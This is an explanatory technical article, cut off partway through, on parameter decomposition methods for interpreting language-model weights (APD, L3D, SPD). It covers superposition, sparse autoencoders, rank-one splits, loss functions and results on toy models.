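# Stochastic and Adversarial Parameter Decomposition: Splitting a Language Model's Weights into Interpretable Parts

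## What it means to decompose a network's weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network into parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms networks learn in training. A trained network consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and nobody can tell what each one does just by looking at it. Parameter decomposition tries to write the whole list as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. If that works, researchers can study one part at a time.

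Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025 in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. In June of that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* with SPD, which needs less compute and works more reliably. The next method was adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a language model of 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. By then the core group had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. It is still an open question whether the network really uses the parts that these methods find, or whether they are only a convenient way of writing down its weights.

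### The pieces of a transformer

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and the matrix holds the weights for those sums. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The vectors that pass through the network are called activations, and they change with the input. Between matrices, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without such a function, a series of matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

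Most modern language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a way that suits interpretability. The model starts with a vector for each token. This vector begins the residual stream, a running total at each position that every later layer adds to. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. The stream does no processing of its own. A final matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

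The network alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately. Its first matrix maps the residual stream to a wider vector, typically four times as wide, whose entries are the neurons. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to this vector, and a second matrix maps the result back to the residual stream.

An attention layer moves information between positions using four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ produce a query vector and a key vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key (multiply matching entries and add the results) gives a score, and a normalising step turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ computes the content to copy from each position. The layer mixes that content according to the shares, and the output matrix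 $W_O$ writes the mixture to the stream. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own slice of the four matrices. An attention layer and an MLP layer together have six matrices. The 67-million-parameter model has four such pairs, which matches the total of 24 matrices in Goodfire's *Paper Summary*.

Anyone who removes something from these matrices needs a way to measure how far the output has moved. For language models the usual measure is the KL divergence. If the intact model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the altered model gives it $Q(t)$, the divergence is

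$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the intact model gives "her" a probability of 80% and "his" 20%. An altered model that gives them 79% and 21% has a divergence of about 0.0003, while one that gives them 50% each has a divergence of about 0.19.

### Why neurons and heads make poor units

The most obvious way to decompose a network is into the layers, heads and neurons that its designers defined. Braun and colleagues grant that a neuron-by-neuron account would be perfectly accurate, but they object that it would be far too long and that many of the neurons would be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

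The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network can store more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small ReLU networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When they were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

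Features stored this way interfere with each other. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so one active feature looks a little like some of the others. But features that are rarely active are seldom active at the same time, and the nonlinearity can filter out much of the noise. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, which leaves room for many more features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

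An attention head can also be too large or too small a unit. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes separate directions inside one head that do different jobs, including marking important entities and handling the start of a sequence. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues report computations that run across several heads at once.

### Decomposing activations instead

The most popular answer to superposition has been to leave the weights alone and decompose the activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ has dimensions, and rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from a few of them:

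$$\mathbf{f}=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and the $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned constants. Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent, which measures how strongly one dictionary direction is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda S(\mathbf{f})$ on active latents, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a less accurate reconstruction. The latents are often active for something a person can name.

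A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, so a researcher can substitute it for the layer when tracing a computation. A per-layer transcoder approximates a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents computed at one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

Researchers must choose the dictionary size, and their choice affects which latents the autoencoder learns. As the dictionary grows, one broad latent tends to split into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of a latent for mathematics that splits into one for algebra and another for geometry. They do not think splitting is always harmful. They found separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase and uppercase L, and separate or combined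 latents might be useful for different purposes. They were more worried about a related problem that they named absorption. A latent that seemed to activate on every token starting with S did not activate on "short", because a latent for that word activated instead. The sparsity penalty causes this, since it is lower when one latent is active than when two are. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

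Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders from the same point in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions. The larger ones contained latents that the smaller ones had missed altogether. They also contained recombinations of latents that the smaller ones already had. The reason is easy to see with three colours and three shapes. Six latents describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them, and the fact that colour and shape are separate properties disappears from view. Leask and colleagues concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, though they thought the tool could still be useful. (One of them, Lee Sharkey, is also an author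 of all three papers on decomposing weights.)

The other complaint about transcoders applies at any dictionary size. A transcoder is a new function fitted to a layer's inputs and outputs, and inside it works differently from the layer it stands in for. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to connect the account to the weights that do the computing. It is then hard to say which weights to edit to change a given behaviour, or how the network will behave on text unlike the text in the study. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* likens work on activations to studying a program through its runtime variables without opening the source code. Weights are harder to read than source code, which is written for people. Working on them directly still has a practical attraction, because attention and MLP layers both consist of matrices, and researchers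 have found it hard to use one activation-based method on both.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

The simplest matrix that does anything at all has rank one. It is the product of a column vector $\mathbf{u}$ and a row vector $\mathbf{v}^\top$, and it acts on an input $\mathbf{x}$ like this:

$$(\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top)\,\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

The dot product measures how much of the direction $\mathbf{v}$ the input contains, and the output is $\mathbf{u}$ scaled by that amount, so it is zero when the input is perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. In other words, a rank-one matrix reads from the direction $\mathbf{v}$ and writes to the direction $\mathbf{u}$. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and the fewest needed is the matrix's rank.

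There are many such sums for the same matrix. Here is one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand part reads the first coordinate of the input and writes $(3,1)$. The right-hand part reads the second coordinate and writes $(1,3)$. But one can equally well write

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

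where one part reads the sum of the two coordinates and writes $(2,2)$, and the other reads their difference and writes $(1,-1)$.

For the input $(1,0)$, the full matrix gives $(3,1)$. In the split by columns, the left-hand part produces all of this output, so deleting the right-hand part would make no difference on this input. In the split by sum and difference, the parts produce $(2,2)$ and $(1,-1)$, and both are necessary. For the input $(1,1)$, the full matrix gives $(4,4)$. Both column parts are necessary here, while the difference part contributes nothing.

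Both splits add up exactly to the matrix, as do infinitely many others, so the weights alone do not determine which parts are right. Parameter decomposition therefore relies on the network's inputs, which can help because some splits need fewer parts per input than others. If every input has a single nonzero coordinate, the split by columns needs only one part each time, while the other split always needs two.

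### Singular values, and why one may want more parts than the rank

Linear algebra offers a standard way to choose a split from the weights alone. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as $\sum_i \sigma_i\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top$, where the read directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the write directions $\mathbf{u}_i$, and each pair has a strength $\sigma_i\ge 0$. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies SVD to attention heads in the image-and-text model CLIP and interprets the vectors as directions that a head reads from and writes to. For the matrix above, SVD returns the split by sum and difference, with strengths 4 and 2, regardless of which inputs the network receives in practice. If two strengths are equal, SVD does not determine a unique split. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix splits equally well along any two perpendicular directions.

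Interpretability researchers tried SVD on the weights of GPT-2 models in 2022, and many of the strongest directions corresponded to recognisable groups of words. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, applies SVD to the MLP weights of GPT-2 models and claims that this takes orders of magnitude less compute than methods that train an auxiliary model. That is an advantage over the three parameter decomposition methods, which all need training.

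The trouble is that SVD cannot return more parts than the rank of the matrix, and superposition gives a reason to want more. Take a matrix that squeezes three features into two dimensions:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of $E$ represents one feature as a direction. $E$ has rank two, so SVD yields two parts, and both are active whenever the first or the second feature appears alone. If we split $E$ into its three columns instead, exactly one part is active for each feature.

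To recover the features, we transpose $E$, treat each row as one part, and apply a ReLU. When only the first feature is present, the squeezed vector is $(1,0)$, and the three rows give $(1,0,-1)$. The $-1$ is interference from the third part, which the ReLU sets to zero, giving the correct output, $(1,0,0)$. Deleting or halving the third part would not change the output for this input. Factorising the matrix alone could not reveal this, because it depends on the ReLU that follows. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly describe VPD as something like SVD with more parts than the rank, in which effects further down the network determine what belongs together.

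### The properties sought

Braun and colleagues treat all the weights of a network as one vector in parameter space, which has one dimension for every weight. A mechanism, a part of the learned computation that the network uses on only some inputs, is then a vector in the same space and can involve many neurons, heads and layers. In their example, the network may store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, but they contend that a single vector in parameter space implements it. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, while setting the weights along it to zero leaves the output on other inputs the same.

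A parameter component is a candidate for such a vector. Each one takes as much memory to store as the whole target model (the trained network under study), so SPD and VPD start with smaller subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. Subcomponents that work together can later form a full component.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) list four properties that the components should have, which each method pursues through its own loss functions. First, the components should sum to the weights of the target model, which is called parameter faithfulness. This is stricter than matching the model's behaviour, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. Second, as few components as possible should matter on any one input. Third, each component should be simple, which for Braun and colleagues means spanning few layers and having low rank. They base the preference for few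 and simple parts on the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest. Fourth, the decomposition should have mechanistic faithfulness, which means that one can ablate (wholly or partly remove) the components that are unimportant on an input *in any combination* and still get the same output.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to avoid feature splitting because of that last condition. Suppose a network has one mechanism $M$ for mathematics. A bad decomposition could list $M$ once for algebra, $M$ again for geometry, and $-M$ as filler. The three add up to $M$, so parameter faithfulness holds. If the geometry copy and the filler are both switched off on an algebra problem, a single part gives the right answer, as in feature splitting. But if only the geometry copy is switched off, the filler cancels the algebra copy and leaves nothing. If only the filler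 is switched off, the network gets $2M$. The decomposition therefore fails the condition. This argument is sound for a decomposition that meets the condition exactly, but a trained one will meet it only approximately.

All of this assumes that the network has separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption openly, noting that a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input would not be modular and could not be decomposed. There is some reason to think real networks are different, because weights have no effect when they read from directions absent from the current activations or feed a ReLU neuron whose output is zero. Many weights are therefore plausibly idle at any given moment, but this doesn't show that they fall into tidy groups that the network uses repeatedly. Braun and colleagues include the caveat "if such mechanisms exist" when stating the field's goal,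 and the 2026 paper has a similar footnote about non-toy networks. The first tests therefore used toy models, where the researchers already knew which mechanisms a correct decomposition should find.

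## The first method: attribution-based decomposition, early 2025

APD searches for whole parameter components directly. The target model's weights form a vector $\theta^*$ with $N$ entries. APD creates $C$ more vectors of the same length, $P_1,\dots,P_C$, with random initial values, and trains them while the target model stays fixed. It uses one loss for parameter faithfulness, one for using few components per input, and one for keeping each component simple. It has no loss for mechanistic faithfulness. Braun and colleagues stated that condition, but checking it directly would require running the network once for every combination of ablations, so they estimated each component's influence instead.

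### One step of training

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target weights and the sum of the components, added up over all weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\Big\|\theta^*-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c\Big\|^2.$$

To decide which components matter on an input $x$, APD runs the target model and computes the derivative of each output $f_o$ with respect to each weight. A derivative gives the change in output per small change in a weight. Multiplying it by the component's own entry for that weight, and adding over all the weights, estimates how far the output would move if one took the component away. The attribution of component $c$ combines these estimates over the $d$ outputs:

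$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x,\theta^*)\cdot P_c\big)^2}.$$

APD then keeps the $k$ components with the largest attributions, adds them together, and runs the network again with only that sum as its weights. If $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the components it keeps and 0 for the rest, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=D\Big(f(x,\theta^*),\;f\big(x,\textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big),$$

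where $D$ measures the distance between the two outputs. Reducing this loss makes the active components better at doing the job alone, which should also raise their attributions on similar inputs. In practice the selection runs over a whole batch of inputs. In one experiment $k$ was 0.211 and the batch had 2,048 inputs, so APD kept the 432 largest attributions in the batch, wherever they fell. An input with nothing going on could then get no components while a busy one got several. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also trained the second run to match activations inside the network, since components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

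The simplicity loss penalises the rank of the active components. Rank is a whole number and has no useful derivative, so APD uses the singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ of each component's matrix in each layer $l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p,\qquad p\le 1.$$

With $p=0.9$, a rank-two matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-one matrix of the same overall size, with singular values 1.41 and 0, has a penalty of about 1.37, so training favours low rank. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$. The method does not split biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, and treats them as active on every input.

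The attributions are a weak substitute for trying ablations. In the earlier bad decomposition into two copies of $M$ and a filler $-M$, all three parts get the same attribution on every input, because squaring in the formula removes the sign. If APD keeps one of them, it is as likely to keep the filler as either copy, and the filler flips the mechanism's sign. The minimality loss would then be large, so training does push against this decomposition, but only through the components that happen to be selected.

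### The argument from shortest descriptions

Braun and colleagues derived these losses from the shortest-description principle. Suppose one has to describe what the network does on an input by listing the components that are active. Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits. Describing its activity takes a further $\alpha$ bits for each rank it contains. The length of the description is then

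$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big).$$

The left-hand term penalizes the number of active components, and the right-hand term penalizes their total rank. Neither has a usable derivative, so APD replaces them with the minimality and simplicity losses above.

The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should count as one component. Let $C$ be 1,024 and $\alpha$ be 8 bits, so a name takes 10 bits. On an input that needs both pieces, listing them separately takes 36 bits and listing them as one rank-two component takes 26. On an input that needs only one, the separate listing takes 18 bits and the merged one still takes 26. Merging therefore saves bits on average if more than 4/9 of the inputs that need either piece need both. In general, the threshold is $\alpha/(\alpha+\log_2 C)$. If $\alpha$ is zero, everything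 merges back into the original network. If $\alpha$ is very large, practically nothing merges.

So $\alpha$ controls how finely APD splits the weights, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, and someone has to choose it. This is a little awkward for a method meant to escape the arbitrary dictionary sizes of sparse autoencoders. They argue that if a layer applies a single linear map to every input, APD should settle on one component, because extra ones would keep the sum from matching the original weights, whereas a transcoder can keep adding narrower latents to describe the map. This limits how many components APD can produce, but $\alpha$ still has to be chosen.

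In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised another difficulty. APD counts the components used on each input, and Filan asked why it doesn't also count the total. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each input needs only three, even if the two sets do the same work. Sharkey replied that the aim was to have fewer components overall. He said that components learn to imitate what the network does, so if it does the same thing on both inputs, the duplicates should merge. Filan pointed out that this assumes there is a correct decomposition for training to approach. Sharkey was undecided about that. He suggested that even in a toy model that somebody designed, the "ground truth" might just be the shortest explanation anyone has. On that view, asking whether the network really uses certain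 parts is close to asking whether a shorter description exists.

### Four toys with assumed answers

The simplest test used the toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. The model applies one matrix $W$ twice to compute $\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$. As with the three-feature matrix $E$ above, the expected mechanisms are the columns of $W$, each in its own matrix with zeros everywhere else. Braun and colleagues tried five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten.

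APD found these columns, but its components were too short. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best match among the components, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.998 in the small version and 0.996 in the larger one. The matching components averaged only 89% of the correct length in the small version and 94% in the larger one. Since the components still summed to $W$, the missing part of each column must have been in other components. The small version was also brittle. It gave these results only when attributions were computed from the components' sum instead of from the target model, a change that did not help in other settings.

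The next toy model was meant to be harder because it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It takes 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise between $-1$ and 1, and should output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its transpose maps the residual stream back to the outputs. One MLP layer with 50 neurons sits between the two matrices. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and interpreted the 100 ReLU functions as 100 mechanisms sharing 50 neurons. They decomposed only the MLP weights, starting with 130 components because some always "die", meaning that no input activates them any more.

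For each input, APD learned a component that used largely the same neurons as the target model used for that input. Braun and colleagues also repeatedly removed a random half of the components. The output changed little when they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. This is the closest the paper comes to testing mechanistic faithfulness, although random halves only show the effect of typical combinations, and a badly chosen combination could do more damage. The distribution of errors had two peaks because some components also carried part of the computation for another input, so removing one of them increased the error whenever that other input was active.

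A two-layer version split the 50 neurons equally between two MLP layers, so each function could use neurons in both. Starting with 200 components, APD again found ones that matched single inputs and spanned both layers, but more components covered two inputs at once.

The researchers wrote the last toy network's weights by hand, so its mechanisms were known with certainty. The network receives a number and four on/off switches, and each switch turns on one trigonometric function. Ten neurons, usually scattered over both layers, approximate each function, and no neuron serves two functions. APD recovered four components that each held mostly one function. However, some contained weights that do not exist in the network, and some output weights for two of the functions ended up in the wrong component. This was the worst decomposition of any of the toys, which is troubling because its correct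 answer was the most certain. Braun and colleagues also picked this result from many runs, since small changes in the settings led to very different outcomes. They suspected that a hand-written network is unusually hard for APD.

### Does the compressed-computation toy have the assumed mechanisms?

The evidence for 100 mechanisms in 50 neurons was the network's error. A simple solution would give one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. Ignoring a function gives an error equal to the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ over the range from $-1$ to 1, which is $1/6$. Since the simple solution ignores half the functions, its average error is $1/12$, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and handled all the inputs similarly, so it seemed to have learned a clever way to share neurons.

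*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), which appeared in June of that year, traced the advantage to an accident in the design. (Stefan Heimersheim, one of the lead authors on the APD paper, supervised the project.) The residual stream carries the inputs around the MLP, and the outputs read them back through the random matrix. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular. They typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of every input leaks into every output. The correct answers contain no such leak, which means that the MLP can lower its error by cancelling it. From the MLP's side, the task is really

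$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_j M_{ij}x_j,$$

where the mixing matrix $M$ holds the corrections for the leak.

This let the researchers vary the leak separately. With $M$ set to zero, the trained network no longer beat the simple solution. While $M$ was small, increasing it reduced the error almost in proportion to its size, and a purely random $M$ gave much the same behaviour as the original design. To test whether the leak merely helps training to discover a neuron-sharing algorithm that would work without it, they took a network trained with the leak and continued training it on the clean task. Its error immediately rose to the simple solution's level or above. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional subspace that $M$ determines. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* leaves part of the network's workings unexplained, hence the "probably",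 but the evidence that the advantage comes from the leak is strong.

Braun and colleagues cautiously chose the new term "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network might not depend on sparse inputs in the way that true computation in superposition should. The critique still weakens their result. The ablation tests stand, since they compare the components with the network itself and not with a theory of it. But the match with 100 "known" mechanisms counts for less when it is unclear that the network has 100 separate mechanisms. With about one active input at a time and $k$ close to one, the training setup itself pushes APD towards one component per input, so the result may partly reflect the data and settings. A network without the residual connection does learn to share its neurons among all 100 functions when trained on the fourth power of the error, which heavily penalises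 ignoring half the inputs. That network would have been a better test, but APD's published results do not include it.

### Why APD did not scale

Storing $C$ full-size components of an $N$-parameter model takes $C\times N$ numbers. This is manageable for the compressed-computation toy, where 130 components of 100,000 weights each make 13 million numbers. For a language model of 67 million parameters, even 10,000 components would take 670 billion numbers, or about 2.7 terabytes at four bytes each. APD's training algorithm stores two more values for every number, which triples the total. Braun and colleagues estimated that in the worst case storage grows with $N^2$, because a larger network may hold proportionally more mechanisms. With one component per parameter, the same language model would need about 18,000 terabytes before training overheads.

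Braun and colleagues replied that components with low rank, or confined to a few layers, need far less storage, and that one could decompose a network one layer at a time. They doubted that training sparse autoencoders on every layer, and then working out the connections between them, would take fewer resources. The attributions also need a backward pass for each output. The toy models have at most 100 outputs, whereas a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. Braun and colleagues hoped that random sampling might cut this to a single pass.

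The settings were a more basic problem. These are the ones behind the published results:

| Toy | $k$ | Weight on faithfulness | Weight on minimality | Weight on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.211 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Compressed computation, two layers | 1.28 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
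| Hand-written functions | 0.2217 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |

Braun and colleagues thought that more uniform settings would probably give similar results. But they reported that the results depended heavily on the loss weights, and less so on $k$, and that finding the right answer often took extensive tuning. With a toy model, one can keep adjusting the settings until the expected components appear, but nobody knows which components to expect in a language model, so there would be no way to tell a good setting from a bad one.

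The choice of $k$ caused problems even when the researchers knew how many inputs to expect. In compressed computation, one input is active on average. They set $k$ to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active inputs than active components. This allowed about 28% more active components than APD needed, and APD used the excess by spreading some computations over several components. With $k$ at exactly 1, fewer computations were spread out, but more components took on two complete functions, because some batches now had too few active components. Restricting each component to rank one in each layer removed most of the problem in the two-layer toy model. SPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in June 2025, does not use $k$. They noted that one would usually not know the right $k$ for a real model in advance.

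The short components in the toy model of superposition have a related cause. The simplicity loss falls whenever singular values get smaller, not only when they reach zero, so it favours shrinking a component that already has the right rank. Braun and colleagues guessed that training balances this pressure against the minimality loss, with each component absorbing small amounts of its neighbours to reproduce the interference in the target's output. In compressed computation, they attributed much of the shrinkage to the surplus places. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD avoids the shrinkage.

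The estimate of importance can also be badly wrong, because a derivative only describes very small changes. Suppose an attention head scores two positions equally, except that one component adds 10 to the score of the correct one. That position then gets 99.995% of the attention, which is so close to the maximum that a small change in the score barely affects it. Based on the derivative, removing the component would lower that position's share by 0.05 percentage points, but the share would actually fall to 50%. The more strongly a component determines where a head attends, the less important it can look. Braun and colleagues named this kind of saturation as a weakness, but their toy models had no attention layers in which it could occur.

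Better attributions would not fix another problem with APD. It measures rank separately in each matrix, so the same computation can count as more complex when a network spreads it over two layers instead of one. Braun and colleagues wanted components that follow the learned algorithm wherever it runs in the network, but they acknowledged that their definition of simplicity still gave layers a special status.

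### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) introduced L3D, another method for decomposing networks in parameter space. L3D relies on derivatives even more heavily than APD. It starts from the observation that if a network is not using some of its weights on an input, small changes to those weights don't change the output. The gradient, which is the list of derivatives with respect to all the weights, then has no component in the directions of those changes. Inputs that rely on the same mechanisms should have gradients that share directions.

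L3D takes an input $x_i$ and compares the network's output with a reference $y_r$, which is its output on another, randomly chosen input. Let $D$ be the distance between them. The gradient $\nabla_W D$ describes which changes to the weights would move the output towards or away from the reference. L3D learns two matrices that compress these gradients and rebuild them:

$$\nabla_W D\approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D.$$

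$V^{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into one number per learned direction, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest tenth of these numbers across the batch, and $V^{\text{out}}$ rebuilds the gradient from the numbers kept. Together they are in effect a sparse autoencoder for gradients. Each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ is a low-rank direction in parameter space, which Chrisman and colleagues call a subnetwork.

Each of these directions is a way of changing the weights that affects some inputs much more than others. The directions do not have to sum to the target weights. They have a fixed length and no preferred sign, so they are not pieces of the network in APD's sense.

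On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Another toy model computed weighted mixtures of ten inputs through five hidden neurons, so its mechanisms had to share weights. The reconstruction error was 6.4% on this model, and the mixing weights Chrisman and colleagues read off from the directions matched the true ones well ($r^2=0.92$). When inputs appeared in groups of five, L3D learned directions for whole groups. The underlying mechanisms should have had rank five, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so a low error does not guarantee that a direction captures the whole mechanism.

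The hardest toy model was a network with four hidden layers that squared each of five inputs. L3D again separated the inputs, but with an error of 32%, probably in large part because keeping a tenth of the numbers left an average of only half a direction per input. Chrisman and colleagues also moved this network's weights a long way along each direction. The relevant output changed a lot and the others only slightly, which suggests that local derivatives were a fair guide to the effects of large changes in this network.

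Unlike APD, L3D was also tested on real models, though only on a small scale. Chrisman and colleagues learned 100 directions for one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The inputs that responded most to a direction usually had something obvious in common. One direction affected the word after "Thank", another the word after "Once upon", and another the name after "Lily and". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and nobody scored the interpretations systematically. For a block of an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the directions were dead and many of the rest were harder to interpret. The examples from the story model also describe what the model is about to predict more than how the attention block helps it do so. Chrisman and colleagues themselves worried that a circuit may be no more informative than the feature it computes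 if one can describe the circuit only by its end result.

They were also unsure how to handle machinery that supports every output and that the more specialised circuits depend on. L3D looks for directions that matter on some inputs and not on others, so it may miss this machinery. In APD, the machinery's weights must end up in some component, because the components must sum to the whole network. L3D has no such requirement, and its reconstruction error shows only how much is missing.

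## Stochastic parameter decomposition, June 2025

APD and L3D used derivatives to estimate the effect of removing part of the weights, while SPD removes parts during training and measures how much the output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues had used random ablations only to check finished decompositions until Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on APD, suggested using them in training.

### Rank-one subcomponents

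SPD gives each weight matrix $W^l$ its own set of $C$ subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{u}^l_c\,\mathbf{v}_c^{l\top}.$$

$C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix, so five features squeezed into two dimensions can still have a subcomponent each. The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, except that it averages over the $N$ weights of the target model instead of adding them up:

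$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\|W^l-\sum_{c}\mathbf{u}^l_c\mathbf{v}_c^{l\top}\Big\|^2.$$

Every subcomponent is a rank-one part of a single matrix, so SPD needs no simplicity loss. A mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers shows up as a group of subcomponents that matter on the same inputs. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition*, an explanatory post from 2025, gives the example of a network that stores the time of day as a direction in a plane, like the hand of a clock. Moving the time forward by three hours is a rotation, which takes two subcomponents. A transcoder would need a separate latent for each time of day.

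### Causal importance

The causal importance $g$ of a subcomponent on an input says how far one can shrink it without changing the output. If $g$ is 0.95, one can shrink it by up to 5%. If $g$ is 0, one can delete it. The mask $m$ that multiplies the subcomponent can take any value from $g$ to 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues write as

$$m^l_c=g^l_c+(1-g^l_c)\,r^l_c,\qquad 0\le r^l_c\le 1.$$

With $W'^l=\sum_c m^l_c\,\mathbf{u}^l_c\mathbf{v}_c^{l\top}$ as the masked matrix, the importances are correct if

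$$f(x,W'^1,\dots,W'^L)\approx f(x,W^1,\dots,W^L)\quad\text{for every choice of the } r^l_c.$$

This is mechanistic faithfulness as a formula.

Measuring the importances directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a small network to predict each one. The network's input is a single number, $h^l_c=\mathbf{v}^l_c\cdot\mathbf{a}^l$, which measures how much of the subcomponent's read direction is present in $\mathbf{a}^l$, the activation vector that enters the matrix in the target model. The network has one hidden layer, with 16 neurons in most of the experiments, and a final function that cuts the result off at 0 and 1.

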